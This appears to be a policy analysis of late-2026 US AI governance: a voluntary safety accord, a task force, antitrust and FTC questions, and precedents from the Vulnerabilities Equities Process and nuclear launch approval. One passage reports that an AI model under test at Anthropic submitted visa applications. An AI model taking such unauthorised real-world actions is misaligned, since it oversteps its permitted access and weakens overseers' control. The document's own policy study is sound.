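Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In context, "morally binding" meant that the signatories had personally and publicly given their word but were not legally required to keep it. The comparison is therefore a poor one, since courts can enforce a constitution.

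Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which suggests he saw less need for further measures.

### Following up the accord

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

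The task force's first action concerned Anthropic, one of the signatories. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system would provide the reporting channel that the accord lacks, but no published rule yet requires companies to use it.

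The task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's outside science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). New laws and rules were not on the agenda.

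The December 3 meeting gave the companies' general promises dates that outsiders can check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which lists SpaceX instead of xAI, now part of the same company. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The January board meeting is only a goal.

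Two signatories had already arranged outside evaluations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it would give six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Because the accord does not define an audit, either company could presumably count these arrangements towards the third layer, although studying a model's behaviour is different from checking every control a company claims to have.

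### The "Super Intelligence" order

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order is separate from the companies' promises in the accord and instructs only the government, not developers.

Agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc reported that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the instruction applies only as far as the law allows. Trump had earlier asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

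Trump's order defines "super intelligence" the same way federal law already defines AI. That definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people, which includes email spam filters as well as frontier models. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

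Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition, and that period ended on November 28. Kratsios was also to advise on whether the new definition should replace the one in the statute. No draft appears to have become public by early December.

A draft would not change what NIST covers, because only Congress can amend the statute. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, such as one limited to systems that outperform experts, NIST's statutory work on AI could shrink, and ordinary tools such as a hospital's chatbot might fall outside it. CAISI would be less affected, since no statute sets out its duties and it can test whatever models developers choose to provide under its agreements.

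### How a pledge can gain legal force

Under the accord's published terms, the companies get nothing in return for their promises, so a court would be unlikely to treat the accord as a contract. A pledge can still gain legal force in other ways.

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had reported serious failures, the FTC could bring a case over the false claim even though no law required the audit. The FTC would have a much harder time acting against a company that promised only to aim for a January board committee meeting and held it in March.

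The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. Under the Safe Harbor programme, which began in 2000, American companies could choose to certify publicly that they followed a set of European privacy principles. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be certified, often after their certification had lapsed. Those cases were easy to prove because a public list showed who was certified. The accord has no such list, although published audit reports could serve a similar purpose.

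The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he may learn early if a signatory falls behind on its pledges. But he would then have to decide whether to act against companies that his task force is trying to keep cooperative. The FTC is investigating AI companies under its consumer-protection powers, but no regulator or court is publicly known to have penalised a company for breaking either set of White House pledges.

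A purchasing agency could also use its contracts to require a vendor to complete the accord's audits and supply the results, and could cancel the purchase if the vendor did not. The General Services Administration's October clause gives the government the right to run its own tests on the models it buys, but that clause came from Trump's purchasing order, not from the accord.

A president can also follow a pledge with an order. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers to report the results of some of the tests they had promised to run, but Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. Legislation lasts longer than an order. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still writes most of its own framework, but it can face a civil penalty for violating it.

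### The antitrust suit

Competition law limits what companies can promise one another. On September 18, 2026, eleven days before the accord, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

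The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers would first have difficulty showing that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by competitors. Public statements of the same opinion by several executives are weak evidence of a secret deal. The companies have also continued to release more powerful models, which makes it hard to identify what the subscribers lost.

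If the companies agreed to slow down, safety would be an uncertain antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable and left any exception to Congress. The president's approval would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the court held that encouragement from federal officials did not excuse oil companies that had acted together to raise prices.

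The four layers of the accord carry little of this risk because each company runs its own controls and hires its own auditor. The regular meetings need more care. Agreeing on a common method for testing whether a model can hack is ordinary standards work, but a joint promise to delay every model above a certain score would restrict what customers could buy. That promise is also the hardest for a company to make alone, since its customers could move to a competitor that had not paused.

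Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Defense Production Act already provides a possible route, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that officials approve and supervise under the Act's procedures. Nothing published about the September accord indicates that the administration used those procedures.

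## A precedent: deciding which software flaws to disclose

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide what to do when one of them finds a previously unknown flaw in software or hardware. They can tell the vendor, which can then fix the flaw, or keep it secret so that spies, the military or the police can use it to break into computers. "Equities" is government jargon for the interests each agency has at stake.

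The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) resembles the AI review that President Trump set up in June 2026. The White House oversees both, much of the work is classified, and both depend on the NSA's knowledge of hacking. But the White House published the VEP's rules in 2017 and has refused to publish those for AI review.

### From a secret policy to a public charter

According to *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026), the NSA's own hackers thought some of the flaws they found were so dangerous that the vendors should know about them. In 2008 and 2009, a working group led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) drew up a common policy for such cases (EPIC, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*). The final version, dated February 16, 2010, was secret.

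The White House first described the process publicly in April 2014, after researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that many websites used. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for two years, which the government denied. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, responded with a blog post listing nine questions officials asked before keeping a flaw secret, such as how badly they needed the intelligence and how likely someone else was to find it.

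The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the policy and obtained a redacted copy. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) noted that the copy did not identify the participating agencies or the authority that heard appeals. Pressure for more openness grew after August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA hacking tools. The Trump administration published a charter on November 15, 2017, which Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented as a response to that pressure.

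### Who decides, and on what grounds

Under the charter, an agency must submit a flaw if it is exploitable, "newly discovered and not publicly known", and unknown to the vendor. The process does not cover flaws that outside researchers report in the government's own systems. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* explains that agencies handle those reports under separate disclosure policies.

The NSA serves as the executive secretariat, which receives submissions, notifies the other agencies and keeps the records. Decisions belong to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and has members from ten bodies:

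- the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI and the CIA
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- Homeland Security, Treasury, State, Energy and Commerce

The charter made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, on the National Security Council staff, the director of the process. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in May 2018, six months after the charter came out.

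The board should favour disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these defensive concerns against the intelligence or criminal evidence the flaw could yield, taking into account whether the government could get it another way. They also consider how companies and foreign governments would react to learning what the United States had known. The charter gives these considerations no numerical weights, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts.

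### One flaw, from discovery to disclosure

Suppose an FBI analyst finds a previously unknown flaw in Lantern, a program that lets hospital staff log in from home. On Monday, March 2, the FBI sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to tell the vendor. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which then have five business days to declare an interest and agree or disagree with the FBI's recommendation.

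By March 10 the CIA has objected, because a foreign ministry it spies on also uses Lantern. Without an objection, the FBI could have told the vendor. The two agencies and the secretariat have seven business days, until March 19, to settle the matter. They fail, and the case goes to the board's next monthly meeting, on April 8. The board can meet sooner in an emergency, for example if criminals have started using the flaw.

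At the meeting, Homeland Security points out that an attacker could use the flaw to shut down a hospital. The CIA replies that it has no other way into the ministry. The members cannot reach a consensus, so they vote, and a majority favors disclosure. The CIA could contest this preliminary decision, which would send the dispute up through the National Security Council's committees of senior officials. It doesn't, so the decision becomes final.

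The FBI should then tell the vendor within seven business days if possible, which would be by April 17, 46 days after the FBI submitted the flaw. An appeal would have taken longer. The FBI also has to check whether the vendor fixes the problem. If the CIA had won, the board would have had to reconsider the flaw every year while it remained secret.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known example of the danger of keeping a flaw secret is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a weakness in how Windows computers share files. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years when it learned that a group called the Shadow Brokers might release it. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The group published the tool in April.

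On May 12, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The US government later blamed North Korea. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military.

The patch had been available for two months by then, but many organisations had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of weeks to do so, though some would still have been running unpatched machines. Nobody outside the government knows whether the board reviewed the flaw. If it did, the members presumably judged that the flaw's intelligence value outweighed the risk, and they may have underestimated the chance that someone would steal the tool.

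Secret flaws can also be very useful. Willcockson cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that used four unknown flaws in Microsoft software to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Many experts attribute it at least partly to the NSA. Because the government rarely confirms such operations, the public mostly hears about the failures.

### What the published figures show

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, promised annual public figures when he released the charter. In December 2019 Congress made reporting a legal duty. The text reproduced by FindLaw required ODNI to send the intelligence committees a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies had submitted, how many they had disclosed, and how many they had excluded from review. A public appendix had to give the number disclosed and the number vendors were known to have patched.

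The first public appendix covered the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, almost six years after Joyce's promise. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosed flaws. Agencies had first submitted 29 of them that year, and the other ten were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by the government. ODNI gave the number patched as "unknown". Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* pointed out that this did not fully meet the legal requirement and that the appendices for earlier years were missing. ODNI does not appear to have published one for any later year either.

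The ten reconsidered flaws are evidence that a decision to keep a flaw is not always permanent. The total disclosed is harder to interpret without the number of flaws submitted. If agencies submitted 45 flaws that year, they disclosed most of them, but if they submitted 400, they disclosed fewer than one in ten. In 2015 the NSA claimed that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

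### Critics and replies

Several exemptions let agencies withhold flaws from the board. One applies when an agreement with a foreign government or a private seller restricts what officials may disclose. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a tool to open a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. It said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter did not rule out similar purchases. Willcockson also notes that the 2010 policy expressly covered contractors, while the charter's definition of a newly discovered flaw does not mention them.

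The exemptions are meant to keep allies and private sellers sharing flaws with American agencies, which they might stop doing if they expected the vendor to hear about each one. But the exemptions also give an agency a reason to buy a flaw on restrictive terms instead of looking for one itself. Congress required ODNI to count the excluded flaws by category, but only in the classified report, so outsiders cannot tell whether exemptions are rare.

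Critics also object to the NSA's several roles. It finds flaws, uses them, runs the secretariat and sits on the board as part of the Defense Department. The charter's supporters can point out that the secretariat does not decide cases and that Commerce, Treasury and other civilian departments have a say. That answers part of the objection, although those departments may have to rely on the NSA's account of how valuable a flaw is. No board member directly represents software companies or their customers.

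The NSA has more formal power in AI review than in decisions about disclosing software flaws, because the June 2026 order provides no board vote and no way for another agency to contest the NSA director's decision.

Critics have worried from the start about the lack of a statute. Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017) noted, six months before the charter came out, that agencies had no legal duty to submit flaws, and the charter did not create one. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at New America's Open Technology Institute, called the charter "policy not law" and warned that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators from both parties had introduced the PATCH Act in May 2017 to write the process into law, but it never left committee. The House passed two other bills on the subject, neither of which became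 law.

In the statement reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, Joyce defended the government's right to keep some flaws secret. He called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep using theirs. He denied that the government had "massive stockpiles" of undisclosed flaws and said he knew of no country that disclosed everything it found. He also argued that American disclosures were unlikely to fix the particular flaws that adversaries were using.

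Others thought the process already went too far. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked for its British counterpart, argued in 2016 that the government had confused public relations with security. They said the process restricted American hackers while their opponents faced no similar limit.

### Publishing the rules and keeping the cases secret

The charter shows that a government can publish its procedure for making classified decisions without revealing the decisions. It names the agencies involved and sets out the questions they consider, the deadlines and the appeals process, but does not reveal which flaws the NSA holds. The government kept similar information secret for years before 2017, and there is no public evidence that releasing it damaged an operation.

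Publishing the VEP charter also let Congress base legal requirements on its text. The 2019 law identifies the charter by title and date and requires figures on the exemptions in paragraph 5.4. Legislators would find it hard to write such a precise duty about the August 2026 framework for AI review, which the public cannot read. Publication also let critics such as Willcockson find gaps in the charter's definitions.

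The case for publishing the AI framework is stronger in one respect, because an AI developer already knows when it has handed over a model, so officials gain less by hiding the procedure from it. With software flaws, a vendor must not learn that the board is discussing a flaw in its product, or it might find and fix the flaw before the board decides.

But officials may not follow a procedure even if it is public. The VEP's record suggests that annual figures need to show how many cases were considered as well as how many had a particular outcome, and that someone outside the executive branch has to press for the figures when they are late. For AI review, comparable figures might cover how many models developers submitted, how many the NSA designated as covered, and how often officials asked for a delay.

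### AI and the volume of flaws

AI models can now find flaws much faster than a board that meets monthly can discuss them. In about two months of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found roughly 160 times as many serious flaws as the government disclosed through the VEP in all of fiscal 2023. Most flaws found this way do not have to go through the VEP, because private researchers can report them directly to vendors. But if NSA staff used an unreleased model to find a flaw that the software's vendor did not know about, the charter would normally require them to submit it. The administration does not appear to have explained how this duty fits with Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for flaws found with AI.

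AI also weakens Joyce's argument that adversaries are unlikely to have found the same flaws. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for unknown flaws. They estimated that outsiders would find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance of someone else disclosing a given flaw within five years is

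1 − (1 − 0.057)^5 ≈ 25%.

If widespread use of AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be about 97%. The 50% figure is only an illustration, but the rate will probably rise if many people run similar models on the same software. That would favour disclosure, because a flaw would stay useful to the NSA for less time and an enemy would be more likely to find it before users had a patch.

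Daniel and Healey argued in September 2026 that the coming large increase in flaws means the government must change how it keeps them for offensive use. In 2021, Willcockson had proposed that Congress write the process into law, with disclosure to the vendor as the default, partly because agencies were getting better at finding flaws. The government could automatically disclose whole categories of flaws, such as those in hospital software, unless an agency objected within a few days. The board could then spend its meetings on the few flaws that agencies badly wanted to keep.

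The administration does not appear to have published a new charter by early December 2026. Congress has been considering a narrower change. Section 710 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require a review of "artificial intelligence security vulnerabilities" under the VEP, according to BillTrack50's summary. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May, but it does not appear to have become law yet.

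The phrase most naturally means flaws in AI systems themselves. The charter was written without these in mind, on the assumption that a flaw belonged to one vendor's product and that the vendor could patch it. But a jailbreak may work on several companies' models at once, and a developer can often make it harder to use without removing it completely.

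## A precedent: approving launches of nuclear material into space

Some spacecraft carry plutonium because they go where sunlight is too weak to power them or keep them warm. The plutonium gives off heat as it decays, and a generator turns that heat into electricity. If the rocket exploded or fell back to Earth, it could scatter radioactive material over people. Federal agencies therefore study the danger before a launch, and since 1977 the White House has had to approve the launches it considers most serious.

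### The 1977 directive

In 1961 President Kennedy reserved the right to make the first official announcement of any launch involving nuclear power. Two years later he issued a wider policy, the White House's *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963). It required agencies planning such experiments to send his science adviser an evaluation of the experiments' importance and possible effects, and to get the president's approval if they expected serious or long-lasting harm.

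President Jimmy Carter replaced both policies on December 14, 1977, with a directive known as NSC-25. It covered federally funded or licensed experiments that might have large-scale harmful effects on the environment. The sponsoring agency had to report to the director of OSTP, who made a recommendation to the president. This rule would not cover a private company training an AI model with its own money, because the government neither funds nor licenses the work.

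NSC-25 set up a separate procedure for nuclear launches. Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues (2019), in *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise*, described how it worked in practice for NASA missions:

- NASA wrote an environmental impact statement and invited public comments.
- The Energy Department, which supplies the plutonium, estimated the probability and consequences of possible accidents in a safety analysis report.
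- A temporary panel from NASA, the Energy and Defense departments and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed that report and wrote its own evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised the panel.
- The director of OSTP approved the launch or passed the decision to the president.

Only the environmental statement had a basis in statute. The panel could criticise the analysis but had no power to stop a launch.

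### Six years and $40 million

OSTP commissioned the study by Buenconsejo and colleagues on how to improve this process. They interviewed nearly 60 specialists and estimated that approval took an average of about six and a half years and cost about $40 million per mission, including about $22 million for the Energy Department's analysis and $8 million for emergency planning.

The process treated very different launches alike. NASA's rules required the full review for any spacecraft carrying at least 1,000 times the "A2 value" of its radioactive material. The A2 value, which comes from international transport rules, is the largest amount of a substance that a shipper may send in dispersible form in a package not designed to survive a severe accident. A small heater with about two grams of plutonium dioxide exceeded the threshold, so it needed the same White House approval as a generator with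 more than two thousand times as much of the material.

Nobody had defined how safe a launch had to be, so analysts tended to keep working until they ran out of time or money. NASA and the Energy Department also treated the panel's questions as orders, although some panel members thought the agencies were free to ignore them.

The final White House review added little. OSTP officials who had worked on two earlier approvals said their review took less than a week. Buenconsejo and colleagues called it a "pro forma, scripted exercise" and noted that no launch had ever been denied approval.

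Despite that record, the review had some use, because the technical reviewers prompted changes long before anyone asked for a signature. In 1997 a Delta II rocket with no nuclear cargo exploded and dropped burning solid fuel on its launch site. The reviewers realised they had no data on how a plutonium generator would survive such a fire, and engineers ran new tests. The panel's comments on Cassini, a Saturn probe launched the same year, led the Energy Department to improve the modules that hold the plutonium.

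### The three tiers of NSPM-20

On August 20, 2019, President Trump replaced the launch procedure in NSC-25 with NSPM-20, a memorandum the White House published as *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. He did not change the rest of NSC-25, including its rules on large-scale experiments.

NSPM-20 gave mission planners numerical safety guidelines for the first time. The guidelines limit the probability of an accident that exposes any member of the public to a given dose of radiation, measured in rem. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

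| Dose to any member of the public | Highest acceptable probability |
| --- | --- |
| More than 25 millirem (0.025 rem) but less than 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

A separate set of thresholds determines who can authorise a government launch:

| Tier | Launches it covers | Who authorises them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Radioactive sources totalling up to and including 100,000 times A2 | Head of the sponsoring agency |
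| II | Sources above 100,000 times A2; any Tier I launch with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of an accident giving someone 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an outside safety review |
| III | Any launch with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of an accident giving someone more than 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The president, or in most cases the director of OSTP |

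The OSTP director can authorise a Tier III launch without passing the request to the president, unless the Defense Department or an intelligence agency is the sponsor. Requests from those sponsors go to the president through the national security adviser.

The president's tier includes launches that comfortably meet the safety guidelines. A launch with a 1 in 500,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem would meet the guideline but still need White House approval. NSPM-20 does not flatly prohibit launches that miss the guideline, such as one with a 1 in 50,000 chance, because officials need only "seek to ensure" that launches meet the limits. A president could approve such a launch after deciding that the mission was worth the extra risk.

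The president has to approve the launch of a reactor fueled with highly enriched uranium because someone could steal the uranium for a bomb, rather than because of its radioactivity. Before the reactor starts, the uranium is only weakly radioactive. The 30 kg in one small design would have three or four curies (a measure of radioactivity), compared with about 60,000 in a plutonium generator.

NSPM-20 also replaced the temporary panel with a permanent Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Its members come from the State, Defense, Energy and Transportation departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, with the NRC joining when appropriate. The board reviews the safety analysis for every government launch in Tiers II and III and looks for gaps. The review starts once the mission has a conceptual design, so that engineers still have time to respond. The memorandum does not ask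 the board to repeat the analysis or do its own.

The board's findings are only advice, so in Tier II the head of the sponsoring agency can approve a launch despite a critical report. The sponsoring agency can also restrict who takes part in a review for national security reasons, after consulting the national security adviser. These rules save time, but they give the sponsor more control than it had when every substantial nuclear launch went to the White House for approval.

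### Mars 2020, from plutonium to signature

NASA launched the Perseverance rover on its Mars 2020 mission in July 2020 with 4.8 kg of plutonium dioxide on board. Its 60,000 curies are equal to about 2,200 terabecquerels, the unit in the transport rules. The 2018 edition of those rules, which NSPM-20 uses, sets A2 for plutonium-238 at 0.001 terabecquerels, so the rover carried

2,200 ÷ 0.001 = 2.2 million times A2.

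That is 22 times the upper limit of Tier I. Buenconsejo and colleagues gave a higher figure for this type of generator, 13 million times A2, apparently using older and stricter values. Either figure would put the launch in at least Tier II.

To estimate the danger, analysts list the ways a launch could fail and work out how likely each failure is to release plutonium:

chance of a release = sum of (chance of each accident × chance that it releases plutonium).

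For example, if an explosion had a 1 in 200 chance of happening, and one in ten such explosions would release plutonium, it would add 1 in 2,000 to the total probability of a release. Computer models then simulate how the wind would carry the material and how much radiation people would receive. A full safety analysis can involve several million simulated launches.

Sandia National Laboratories (2019), which works for the Energy Department, assessed these risks for NASA's environmental statement. NASA put the chance of an accident that released plutonium at 1 in 960, according to a release carried by SpaceRef. In such an accident, the most exposed person near the launch site would receive roughly 0.2 rem (about eight months of natural background radiation). NSPM-20 allows a probability of up to 1 in 100 for a dose of that size, about ten times NASA's estimate. A rare, severe accident could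 presumably expose someone to more, so these two figures do not establish whether the launch would have belonged in Tier III.

The generator and spacecraft resembled those of a 2011 Mars mission, so the Energy Department decided in 2017 to analyse only the differences. In February 2018, all five of the review panel's coordinators, including NASA's, signed a memo objecting to the shortcut and warning that the panel might not finish in time for the launch. There was no formal procedure for settling the dispute.

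Sandia also wrote the final safety analysis report, which it described as essential for presidential approval under NSC-25 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2020), although Trump had signed a newer directive, NSPM-20, almost a year before the launch. Under NSC-25, the director of OSTP would normally have given the approval. For New Horizons, the Pluto probe launched in 2006, the director signed a single sentence of approval citing the safety report, the panel's evaluation and the emergency plans.

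### Whether the reform helped

No published study appears to have measured whether NSPM-20 saved time or money. Mars 2020 is a poor test, since agencies had done most of the work before the rules changed. Two launches planned for 2028 should provide better evidence. According to World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026), they are Dragonfly, a plutonium-powered aircraft for Saturn's moon Titan, and Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a reactor-powered spacecraft that would fly to Mars. The reactor would start 48 hours into the mission, after the spacecraft had escaped Earth's gravity.

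The White House still sees approval as a possible source of delay. On April 14, 2026, OSTP issued a plan to have a reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030 and another in orbit by 2031, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In the plan, the White House (2026) told agencies to look for savings in safety analysis and launch approval, for example by accepting one another's analyses. The instruction is weak evidence that the 2019 reform failed, because the plan concerns reactors and the United States has launched only one, in 1965.

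The plan puts OSTP in an awkward position. The office coordinates the reactor programme and must report on obstacles to it, but its director could also have to decide whether one of the programme's reactors is safe to launch.

NSPM-20 appears unchanged. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which the White House issued in August, overrides earlier presidential memoranda only where they conflict with it, and it contains no rules on nuclear launches. The Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies*, the Commerce Department's list of current policies, still includes the 2019 memorandum.

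### How far the comparison with AI goes

The most useful part of NSPM-20 for AI is its system for sending cases to more senior officials. The amount of radioactive material is a quick first test, and the safety analysis can then move a launch into a higher tier. Biden's 2023 compute thresholds were only a first test of this kind. The June 2026 order has a single classified threshold for hacking ability and no higher tier for exceptionally dangerous models. With public tiers, a developer could tell in advance which official would handle its model, and agencies could deal with ordinary cases without involving the White House.

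NSPM-20 also makes clear who is responsible. A NASA administrator who authorises a Tier II launch cannot claim that another office made the decision. By contrast, people briefed on the August 2026 framework for AI review described several offices sharing the work, with none in charge. The nuclear board also gives its technical opinion before a political official decides, which makes it easier to see when the official has overruled the experts.

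The numerical thresholds are much harder to transfer to AI. Engineers can set fire to rocket fuel beside a test module and measure the damage, and doctors have a common unit for the radiation a person receives. CAISI can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack, but there is no accepted way to convert that score into the probability that an attack will shut down a hospital. That probability depends on who uses the model, how hard they try and how well the hospital defends itself. An AI rule with a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 would look precise but have little evidence to support it.

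The timing of the risk also differs. The risk to people on Earth had almost ended once Perseverance was on its way to Mars, but exposure to an AI model is greatest after its release, and users may find new ways to misuse it months later. Officials would miss these if they approved the model once and did not keep testing it after release.

Launches are also rare. In recent decades the United States has flown fewer than two plutonium-powered missions per decade, whereas AI companies released six models in three months in 2026. A six-year review would be useless for a model that its developer expects to replace within a year. NSPM-20 lets agencies reuse an earlier safety analysis if a new mission stays within the conditions it covered, and AI testers could similarly reuse earlier analyses for minor updates. But the Mars 2020 dispute shows that reviewers can disagree about whether a mission stays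 within those conditions, even when the hardware is nearly identical. A little extra training can also change a model's abilities in ways its developer did not expect.

The most important difference is legal. NASA works for the president, who can tell it to delay a launch. A private AI developer is more like a company launching its own spacecraft. Such a company does not need the president's authorisation, even in Tier III. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers, under a power that Congress granted.

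## Proposals to put model review into law

Congress has not given any agency power over AI models like the Transportation Department's power over commercial launches. Members of both parties have proposed doing so several times since 2025, but none of their bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bills already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

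### A legal basis for CAISI

The least controversial bills would write CAISI's duties into law without making its tests mandatory. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, revived the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also create an AI center by statute. A version dated June 22 would give the Commerce Department 60 days after enactment to set up the center at NIST.

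A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. The annual amount is nearly seven times CAISI's 2026 funding. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

These provisions would not let CAISI block a release, so a developer would have no decision to appeal. They would mainly protect CAISI, because a commerce secretary could no longer close it by announcement, though a president who disliked its work could still leave its senior posts empty.

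### Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory tests

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went much further in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start a classified testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights.

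A developer that released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights would count as a release, so the bill would cover the open-weight models that the August 2026 framework leaves out.

The bill sets no passing score and has no appeal procedure. The Department of Energy would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could then release its model even if the model had done badly. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

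Some of the definitions would be hard to apply. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that ignores a word limit. Testers would also have to estimate the likelihood of "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test can measure. In June 2026, the latest action listed on Legisletter's page tracking the bill, *S. 2938*, was still its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

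### The White House's March 2026 recommendations

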